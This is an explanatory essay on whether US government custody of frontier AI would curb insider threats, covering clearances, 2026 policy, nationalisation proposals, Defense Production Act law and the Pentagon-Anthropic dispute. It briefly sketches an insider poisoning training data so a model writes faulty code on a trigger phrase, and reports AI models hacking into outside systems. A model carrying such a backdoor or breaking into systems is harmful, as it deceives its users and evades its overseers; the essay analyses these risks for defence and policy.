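# Government custody of frontier AI and the insider problem: clearances, secrecy and who holds the keys

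## What an AI lab insider is, and what a state security regime contains

Frontier AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI models. People inside these companies can copy, change and run the models, often before anyone outside has heard of them. An insider is a person whose authorised access lets them steal, sabotage or misuse a system. The term covers everyone with such access, from a junior engineer paid by a foreign government to the chief executive.

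Governments have dealt with insiders for decades in nuclear weapons and intelligence work. They investigate the people, restrict the information by law and guard the dangerous objects. This combination is a state security regime, and some people now want to put the AI labs under one, mainly because they doubt that a company can police its own staff and leaders. Critics reply that the dangerous insider would then be a government employee, that officials could use the rules to punish dissent, and that the public would no longer be able to see the work. Most of the proposals are American, and so are the best-documented precedents.

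### What a lab has to guard

The most obvious item is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training is a very long computation that adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and the result is a file. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without having paid for the training. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. A lab cannot take back a stolen copy. It can monitor its customers' requests and cut off those who want help with a weapon, but those checks run on the lab's own computers, so they don't cover a copy that a thief runs elsewhere.

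Training methods are harder to secure. They include the code, the choice of data, the settings that worked and the long record of what failed. An experienced researcher remembers much of this and leaves work with it every day.

Besides knowing secrets, some insiders can run or alter the model. An employee with the right permissions can switch off safeguards that apply to every customer, start thousands of copies at once, or retrain the model to behave differently from then on. This matters more when a lab keeps its strongest systems to itself. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, argues that the best AI capabilities in the world belong to undisclosed models that only company staff can use. The institute is concerned about a loophole in government testing, but this secrecy also means that, for some period, only the lab's own staff can misuse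 its most capable system, and outsiders may not know the system exists.

### The thief, the saboteur and the person who wants power

A thief or spy has to get the model's weights out of the lab, so anything that keeps the file in place is a defence. Suppose an engineer who works for a foreign intelligence service copies the weights and tries to send them out over the lab's network. If the lab caps outgoing data at one megabyte per second, sending two terabytes takes about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

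A saboteur does not need to take data out of the lab, so a cap on outgoing data would not stop one. For example, an engineer might slip documents into the training data so that the finished model writes subtly faulty code whenever a certain phrase comes up. Requiring a second person to review every change to the data, and testing the finished model thoroughly, could catch this.

Tighter security protects the weights from people who aren't authorised to access them. A chief executive could have the model trained to secretly favour the executive's own interests, or set thousands of copies to work on gaining a hold over competitors and politicians, without moving the weights. The second reviewer works for the executive, and every step may be validly authorised because the executive grants the authorisations. Tighter security can even help the executive, since fewer colleagues see what the system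 is doing.

The roles can overlap (someone who wants power may begin by stealing a copy), but they call for different defences, and security specialists have given most of their attention to theft and sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank the work that would do most to secure AI. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first for importance. Hardware that shields weights, code and data while a computer is using them ranked fourth, and a tamper-resistant module for storing weights ranked eighth. Vetting for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities is on the wider agenda but missed the top ten for importance. None of those ten explicitly covers an executive who misuses a system that he or she legitimately controls.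 The closest is the storage module, whose stated purpose is to guard weights against "theft or misuse".

That ranking warrants some caution. Several of the authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to frontier labs, and they disclose that a number of the recommendations match its business. RAND, the research organisation that employs other authors, had independent reviewers look for bias. Still, a security vendor can offer little protection against its own client's chief executive, so that problem may have received less attention than it deserves.

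### Clearance, classification and custody

A security clearance is a government decision that a person may have access to classified information. Investigators look into an applicant's finances, foreign ties, criminal record and personal conduct, and an official then decides whether to trust the applicant at a given level. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A clearance holder also needs a work-related reason to see a particular document, and some material belongs to a compartment, a subdivision of classified information open only to people whom officials have admitted individually. Agencies keep checking cleared people, increasingly through continuous vetting, which uses automated record checks between, or in place of, periodic reinvestigations. These checks judge a person by their past and do not limit what a trusted person can do with the system on an ordinary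 working day.

Classification is a legal restriction on who may see information, backed by criminal penalties. American officials set the level by how much damage they expect disclosure to do. Under the executive order that governs most of the system, they may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a private lab's training methods fall outside it until the government owns or controls them. Nuclear weapons design is the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act treats such information as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person produced it. Classification makes theft harder and riskier, but it also shuts out people who might notice misuse, such as journalists, outside researchers and most members of Congress.

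Government custody is physical and legal control of the models and computers by the state, whoever owns the company. People often confuse it with nationalisation, the transfer of a company or its assets to state ownership, but either can exist without the other. A lab could keep its shareholders and staff while its model weights sat in a government data centre under government guard. A state could also buy a lab and let the same engineers keep their access to the models. Soft nationalisation is a looser term for growing government control over a company through contracts, orders, vetting or shareholdings, without full ownership.

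Custody of weights is also a stranger task than custody of a warhead, because someone can copy weights without anything going missing. A custodian therefore has to account for every copy, including those loaded on chips that are running the model. Custody also always involves keyholders, the people or bodies who must consent before anyone can train, change or use the system in a given way. If there is only one keyholder, custody protects against everyone else but doesn't prevent that keyholder from misusing the system.

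A state security regime might remove the insider risk, reduce it, or move it. Removing it would mean leaving nobody in a position to steal, sabotage or misuse the system. Reducing it would mean that fewer people were in that position, or that each could do less harm. If the risk moves, there may be as many dangerous people as before, but they would be officials, officers and contractors instead of engineers and executives. The effect may differ between kinds of insider. A regime could make theft much rarer while strengthening the position of someone who wants power, particularly at the top, where vetting stops. An American president, for example, has access to classified information by virtue of the office and holds no clearance.

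### Where American policy stood in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States had not put the frontier labs under a regime of this kind, and state custody was only a proposal. The existing arrangements, from June and September, were mostly voluntary, and some borrowed from the security world.

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order gives federal agencies two main tasks, which are to harden government systems against attacks that use AI and to work with companies on AI security. Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* notes that the president expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permit requirements for building or distributing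 models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and the security of classified networks, uses a classified benchmark of systems' abilities in cyber operations to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to share such models with the government before release.

A companion memorandum on national security, NSPM-11, involves the government more closely in the labs. Horizon explains in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering federal work, that the NSA's AI Security Center is to build partnerships with willing companies. It may help them vet personnel, stage mock attacks with them and harden their data centres. So by the summer two parts of the state security regime existed in limited form (government help in vetting staff and a classified threshold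 for deciding which models matter), but the government had not taken custody of frontier AI.

One step that June was compulsory. The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to a specific frontier model, as Horizon also records. Until then, those controls had mostly concerned chips and the machines that make them. RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes that month's measures in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* as a "quiet relocation" of the question of who may use these models, away from open politics. That seems right, but a government that decides who abroad may use a model controls access to it, while the company keeps the weights.

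On September 29, after a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside computer systems, Trump and six executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. The document is very short, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and "police yourselves".

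The companies committed themselves to four layers of controls and auditing, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that faults get fixed.
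3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Almost all of this concerns the conduct of models. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a requirement that companies ensure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". None of the four layers mentions staff vetting or an employee who copies the weights. The board committee is the only layer above a chief executive, and it depends on people below the chief executive for much of what it learns. That matters because executives can overrule staff who see a problem. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported, in a story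 that Basu relays, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The accord is also unenforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that the White House had announced no mechanism to uphold it. The companies already took some of the steps or had already promised them, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The signatories left room for turning the steps into law later, and both Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord a start. But legislation did not look close. Duball reported that Trump still opposed it and that Congress was at an impasse.

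The main change since then came five days later, on 4 October, when Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that will coordinate federal work on AI (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). He also named the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office as members. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff. The choice of an intelligence chief is telling, but the appointment gives him no control over frontier AI, because the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

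People were already arguing over whether to go further. In June, the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejected the new calls for state control, comparing them to those made during earlier revolutions in communications technology. On 30 October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued the opposite in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He called AI a weapon of mass destruction and wanted it out of the hands of "oligarchs". A month earlier, six of the companies had signed a promise to police themselves.

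## The case for government custody as protection against lab insiders

The case for government custody runs as follows:

1. The most capable AI systems could become decisive, meaning that whoever controls them could overpower rival states or their own government.
2. The labs can't protect such systems from their own people. Their security is too weak to stop a spy or a rogue employee, and their boards are too weak to stop a chief executive.
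3. Only the state has counterintelligence services, criminal penalties for leaking secrets and a lawful chain of command.
4. So the state should hold the systems.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defends all four steps. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI have gathered the most evidence that labs can't restrain their own people. They think securing the systems would require the state, but they don't commit to one form of government control. Spencer Ackerman wants public ownership of the companies for democratic reasons. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, also want public ownership, though they don't expect AI to become decisive.

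The first three claims are not enough to justify custody, because a government could warn the labs about spies, prosecute thieves and set security rules while the companies kept the weights. Advocates therefore also have to argue that such help and rules would not be enough. They mostly argue from incentives, saying that a company in a race will not slow down to protect something whose loss would mainly hurt the country.

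### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Much of the current debate goes back to June 2024, when Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays on how fast AI would advance and how governments would respond. OpenAI had fired him that April. By his account, which The New Atlantis relays in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety research document, which OpenAI regarded as a leak. He launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence alongside the essays, so he has both inside knowledge of a lab and a financial interest in the technology.

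In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner mainly forecasts some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, because officials would not leave superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) to a start-up. No such project existed in early December 2026, but his dates have not passed. He also argues for such a project on the grounds that the alternatives are worse, partly because of insiders.

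He thinks a private company probably can't hold out against Chinese intelligence if stealing the weights becomes its top priority. Holding out would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF (a secure facility for handling classified information) and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. It would also take physical protection for data centres that he thinks only a government can provide. In 2024, he wrote, labs did no vetting and had so few internal controls that employees "could go rogue unnoticed".

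Aschenbrenner also worries about chief executives. Someone planning a coup normally needs helpers, who can refuse. He argues that a chief executive with superintelligence would not need the lab's staff, because AI would already have replaced most of them. He would rather rely on the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, which have restrained American governments for a long time. He writes that special governance structures at AI labs, on the other hand, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

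That comparison is weaker than it looks, because if AI can replace the staff whose refusal would stop a chief executive, it can also replace many of the officers and civil servants whose refusal would stop a president. The long record of those checks comes from a time when using power took many people. Aschenbrenner sees part of the problem, noting that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project and suggesting that the Senate confirm the key officials this time. But he writes that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would operate. He has "no illusions about the government" and is not confident that its project would be competent, only that start-ups are a worse bet.

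Situational Awareness describes an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between labs, cloud companies and the government. It does not insist on state ownership. Private firms help make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so this proposal would leave far more in private hands than the nuclear precedent. It would also leave many of the same engineers and executives working on the models.

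### Gladstone's evidence against the labs

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to document the labs' weaknesses. Over 12 months, Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. They also toured a data centre with some of the former special forces operators to look for ways to attack it. They concluded that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab.

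A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws at the lab. One could give users access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee take weights off the company's servers undetected. The researcher said managers and security teams had known about the flaws for months without acting. The researcher did not know whether anyone had fixed them.

One former OpenAI researcher suggested, explicitly as a guess, that company leaders know about the spying but leave holes like these open because they expect the government to punish them only lightly, whereas serious security could make them lose the race. The argument for custody needs an explanation of this kind. If a company pays the full cost of security but bears only part of the harm from a theft, it will spend too little on security, however good the advice it gets.

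Harris and Harris also argue that guarding a building can't protect the training methods. Researchers told them that a single insight might make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. They therefore say a serious project would question staff about their travel and where their relatives live, monitor their communications continuously, and inspect their personal phones and laptops. They describe such measures as "privacy-violating" but basic for any government project that might produce weapons of mass destruction. They also want a faster and more thorough clearance process than the government's own.

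These demands would fall hardest on foreign-born staff, who make up "well over 50%" of researchers, according to a senior figure at one lab. According to the report, Chinese intelligence pressures people through relatives and assets in China and targets ethnic Chinese abroad, including some American citizens. The pressure may well be real, but the report gives no figure for how many lab employees have faced it or given in. A regime based on this concern could easily treat a whole ethnic group as suspects.

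The former operators and intelligence officers insisted that defence alone would fail. They wanted the project tied to a counterintelligence team that hunts for spies and attacks the services that send them. A private company can't lawfully run such operations, so this is a better argument for state involvement than the need for locks or passwords, which a lab can buy.

The report is just as harsh about the labs' leaders. One former OpenAI researcher said that "the function of the Board is to pretend to oversee the company". Another researcher described the chief executive of a leading lab as power-hungry and willing to trade away national security for a better chance of controlling superintelligence. The brothers asked several others who had worked with or around this executive, and most of them broadly agreed. Some current OpenAI employees rejected the criticism of the board.

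Nearly all of this testimony is anonymous, and the published text is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't check most of it. Harris and Harris's most sweeping conclusion, that Americans "should assume" China knows every algorithmic secret the labs have, rests largely on the judgement of former officials. It is a cautious basis for planning but isn't proof of theft. Some public cases support them, including that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms. In April 2025, Harris and Harris already thought most labs had improved their security somewhat.

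The report also contains a serious argument against its own position, which is that a political appointee on a four-year term "might end up wielding more power than any leader in history ever has". Harris and Harris explain that this is hard to prevent because few people can know what the project is doing if it is to stay secure, yet enough people must know to object to abuse. They want checks in place from the start, with several leaders signing off on major decisions, but they say nobody has experience designing oversight for such a project.

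### Public ownership for other reasons

Ackerman's argument is about the AI companies themselves and has little to do with Chinese spies. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), an expanded version of his October column, he calls control of AI a "sovereignty question" and says the owners should get nothing for their companies. He points to employees who think their own products might kill everyone. He argues that people outside the labs can't tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or exaggerating to raise money, and he finds either possibility disqualifying.

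Ackerman agrees with Aschenbrenner that the executives should not have this power, but he doesn't trust the security agencies with it either. He complains that AI is "embedding itself within the Security State". Yet he wants to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president emergency powers over private industry. Using it would put the companies under the same executive branch that runs the security agencies, so public ownership would need some other arrangement to keep the agencies out.

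Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that if investors decide the two companies will never earn enough, the government should take them over as they collapse and split them in two. The research side would become something like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress, and the computing side would run like a public water or electricity utility. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs. Neither company had collapsed by early December, so the condition for their proposal had not been met.

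Their plan would do little against theft, and they don't present it as a security measure. They and Aschenbrenner can both use the word "nationalise", but they mean incompatible institutions. They want the most important models to be "open, transparent and responsive" to the public, while Aschenbrenner wants researchers in a SCIF. They also think that free competitors match the leading models within months, making them near-commodities, and that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence is fanciful. That would leave much less worth stealing, but if Aschenbrenner is right, their openness would give away a weapon.

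Public ownership does address one kind of insider, the executive who uses a model for private ends. Schneier and Sanders mention a mild version of this, in which a company takes money from advertisers to have its model promote their brands. Congress could question a public lab about such practices and cut its budget if the answers were bad. This accountability depends on openness, so a secret project would lose much of it.

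### A bugged conference room and years of warnings

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that the company determined the device had been there since about 28 September, and that security cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there.

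The complaint also alleges that he used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of executives (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*). It further alleges that he returned to the room on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television, and that security staff found a second recorder in his unattended bag.

Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit the former OpenAI worker for an AI venture, but they have not said why the worker wanted the recordings, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). His lawyers say he had lived in the United States for 15 years, was about to become a citizen, and had booked his family's flights to Saudi Arabia, for paternity leave, more than two weeks before the alleged bugging. He is charged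 with illegally intercepting conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, and has not been convicted. He was out on a $1 million bond when prosecutors asked a judge to return him to custody, KQED reported on 3 December in *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

If the allegations are true, an ordinary engineer was able to get a recorder into a room where executives discussed research and dealings with the government. That wouldn't show that anyone took weights or that a foreign state ordered the operation. The existing system also partly worked without government custody, since the company found the device within about two days and the state made the arrest. Jay Clayton nevertheless cited the case as a reason the Super Intelligence Force he leads was so important. In DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider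 threat problem*, researchers concluded more narrowly that AI companies need tighter limits on what employees can access.

Some former employees were not surprised by the bug. Five people told Reuters that staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), the Reuters story as carried by AsiaOne, describes a single repository that held most of the company's code. Anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The amount of code may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them.

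OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain the weights. That is an important limit, but the training methods are worth stealing too. To explain the delay, the sources said some staff came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Five unnamed people at one company can't establish how the whole industry behaves, though their account fits what Harris and Harris heard. According to one source, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August, before the recorder turned up. So a lab can tighten its security without a government takeover if it decides that security is worth the delay.

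Labs have also recruited former intelligence officials. In June 2024, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA until that February, to its board. An appointment like this suggests that a company knows it lacks experience with spies, and it can provide some. But a former director no longer has the agency's legal powers, and having one board member with an intelligence background doesn't prove that the board can restrain a chief executive.

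### Talent, speed, cost and the nuclear analogy

The most immediate practical objection is that good researchers would leave. Harris and Harris accept that some would refuse to move from San Francisco to a remote site and live under surveillance, but they "suspect" that many see the work as "a calling rather than a job" and would put up with a lot to avoid being left behind. Their reply leaves out those who would fail the vetting. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let anyone unhappy with that go elsewhere. That may be fine for their purposes, but it is a problem for protection against insiders, because those who leave take their knowledge of the training methods with them.

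Vetting, isolation and monitoring would also slow the work down. Harris and Harris don't deny this, and they say that losing to China through excessive security would be as bad as losing through theft. They want the government to help fund tools that make secure work less painful. Their main reply is that the United States has no real lead until it secures the labs, so speed without security helps China as well. The strength of that reply depends on how much China is stealing. If it gets nearly everything, the labs have little lead to lose by slowing down, but if it gets only fragments, the delay could give away a lead they actually have. Chinese models trail by only a few months, but that doesn't show how much is being stolen, since theft, published research and good engineering could each help explain the small gap.

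Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists whom Harris and Harris consulted, including some inside government, doubted that the government could run such a project from day to day. Their report proposes limiting officials to high-level supervision and to monitoring security, control of the AI and the chain of command, while the labs supply the expertise. This would probably make the project more competent, but it would remove some of the protection that custody was supposed to provide. The lab's engineers would still work directly on the models, and officials who understood the work less well would have to notice when an engineer did something wrong.

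Money is another difficulty. The report said in 2025 that the largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion a year on infrastructure, equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. It suggests letting private investors keep earning returns while the government pays for security and oversight. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* adds that political conditions, such as union-only staffing or American-made equipment, would make public data centres more expensive and slower to build. It also predicts that whoever holds power will influence which sources a model trusts, and better security would not prevent that.

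In a June essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer objects to the whole idea on economic grounds. He argues that firms in a market discover what works by trying different things, while a government with a stake in AI would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He thinks broad taxes or generally applicable regulations could address concerns about AI without government ownership. Aschenbrenner replies that civilian uses would return to private companies after the dangerous period, much as Boeing went from building bombers for the military to building the 707 airliner. He leaves open who would decide that the danger had passed. Taxes would not help catch spies, however, and Thierer's objection is strongest against plans to own the companies. It has less force against a government that guards the weights and lets firms keep competing.

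Most of the advocates' writing and some official statements draw on the nuclear analogy. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, accepts that the comparison captures the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. But the harm from a lab chief's decision to release a model comes later, when some of its many users use it maliciously, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Harris and Harris also recognise that a nuclear crew can do little except aim and launch, whereas people can ask an AI system for almost anything. A launch code is therefore a poor model for controlling AI.

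The nuclear analogy also does little to support the claim that government custody would provide a safer chain of command. Gibbons notes that an American president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch, that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and that some members of Congress have proposed limits on it. Someone who worries about one executive controlling a decisive technology will find little reassurance in giving one president the final decision.

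## Forms of government control and the legal powers behind them

The most extreme form of government control over frontier AI gives a president the final decision. In less extreme forms, officials can test a lab's models, write conditions into contracts, work inside the lab, buy shares or issue orders. How each arrangement affects the risk from insiders depends on who employs the staff, who can copy the weights, who can order the model's use for a particular purpose, and who can refuse.

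### From early access to full ownership

In their usual form, running roughly from least control to most, the arrangements work like this:

| Arrangement | Who employs the staff | Who can copy the weights | Who can order a use | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing and early access | The company | Company staff | The company | The company, at any point |
| Security conditions in contracts | The company | Company staff, plus administrators of any copy on government systems | The company, and the agency within the contract's terms | Either side, by not signing |
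| Embedded officials | The company, with a few officials on site | Company staff | The company | The company; officials can object and report |
| Government shareholding | The company | Company staff | Executives, under a board that officials may influence | Executives, the board, and officials if their shares carry a veto |
| Compulsory orders | The company | Company staff, plus the agency if it orders delivery | The president or a delegate, within the statute | The company, by going to court |
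| Public-private project | Mostly the companies | Company engineers and government custodians | Whoever the founding agreement names | Whoever the founding agreement names |
| One state-run project | The government or its contractor | Project engineers and custodians | Officials, up to the president | Officials and staff who reject an illegal order |
| Full ownership | The state or a company it owns | Mostly the same engineers as before | Managers whom the state appoints | No private owner; otherwise it depends on the founding law |

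The order is approximate because the terms of an arrangement matter more than its label. In 2025 the government took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel and agreed to have no seat on the board. The same year it gained more say over US Steel through a single "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters.

The government can place officials inside a lab without running it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at American power reactors, where they watch the operators but don't operate anything. Even in a state-run project, the staff may work for a private contractor, as most of the scientists do at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory.

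A government can combine several of these arrangements, which is how soft nationalisation usually proceeds. Officials may only want a say over particular uses, such as cyber operations, and can get it without buying a company. Buying one would be expensive, and Google's and Meta's AI work is tightly connected to the rest of their businesses. These obstacles may not be permanent, because officials would probably worry much less about the price if they became convinced that an AI system could decide a war.

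### What the law lets officials compel

Testing agreements and contracts require the company's consent. If a company refuses, officials need a legal power to compel it, and they usually turn to the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

The Defense Production Act lets the president make a company accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them ahead of other orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilful disobedience is a crime, although the maximum penalty is only a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Another part of the act lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers of the largest models report on their training, their protection of the weights and their safety tests. President Trump revoked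 the order in January 2025.

It is less clear whether the act can force a lab to hand over a model. The government's case is strongest if the company already sells the model, because officials could say they are buying an existing product and want to be served before other customers. But under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject such an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. A lab could argue that a ban on certain uses is one of those terms, and the government could reply that "terms of sale" means things like price and payment.

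An order to alter a model, for example by retraining it to stop refusing certain military tasks, is harder to defend. The same rules let a supplier turn down an order for an item it doesn't supply, and the retrained model would arguably be a new item. A lab might also argue that the government was compelling it to speak, since training shapes what a model says. The government would answer that the statute covers services as well as goods, and that defence contractors routinely build to military specifications. I think the lab has the stronger argument. The order would also be risky in practice, because the unwilling engineers doing the retraining would be very well placed to sabotage it.

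The rules also let a supplier refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. This exception fits a model that a lab keeps entirely to itself, but the executive branch wrote the rules and could change them.

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the main precedent on whether a president could take over a lab in an emergency without a statute authorizing it. President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

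Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown* became the usual test of presidential power. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. Declaring a national emergency activates only powers that Congress has already written into law, so it doesn't exempt a president from this test. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A court might infer that Congress doesn't want presidents seizing companies under the act. *Youngstown* gives a lab much less protection when officials can cite a statute that covers their action.

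Even if a seizure is lawful, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and courts usually start from market value. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. The government might therefore owe money for copying a lab's weights even if the lab kept its own copy, because the secret would be worth less. Temporary control can also count as a taking. After the government took over a coal mine during the Second World War, the Court made it cover losses its control had caused.

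The duty to pay compensation is a serious difficulty for Spencer Ackerman's proposal to take the AI companies and pay the owners nothing. At market value, the bill would be huge. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported in the spring of 2026 that a funding round would value Anthropic alone at more than $900 billion. But compensation usually comes after the taking, so the duty makes a lawful taking expensive without preventing it.

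The government can simply refuse to buy from a company, but two statutes go further and let officials exclude a supplier as a security risk. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers manipulation by "any person". In 2026 the Pentagon used both statutes against Anthropic.

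### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of what followed. From March 2025, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, versions of the model made for national security customers. The department's security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

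Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

In the autumn of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

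Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without them. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since Hegseth would be treating the company as a danger to national security in one case and as essential in the other.

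Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. He did not carry out the Defense Production Act threat, so the courts never had to decide whether it would have been lawful.

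The formal justification was a four-page memorandum, dated 2 March, in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and a time when one of its executives questioned Claude's use in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked that episode to the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Yet on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "we are very close here".

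Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit declined to do the same on 8 April. The court's judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

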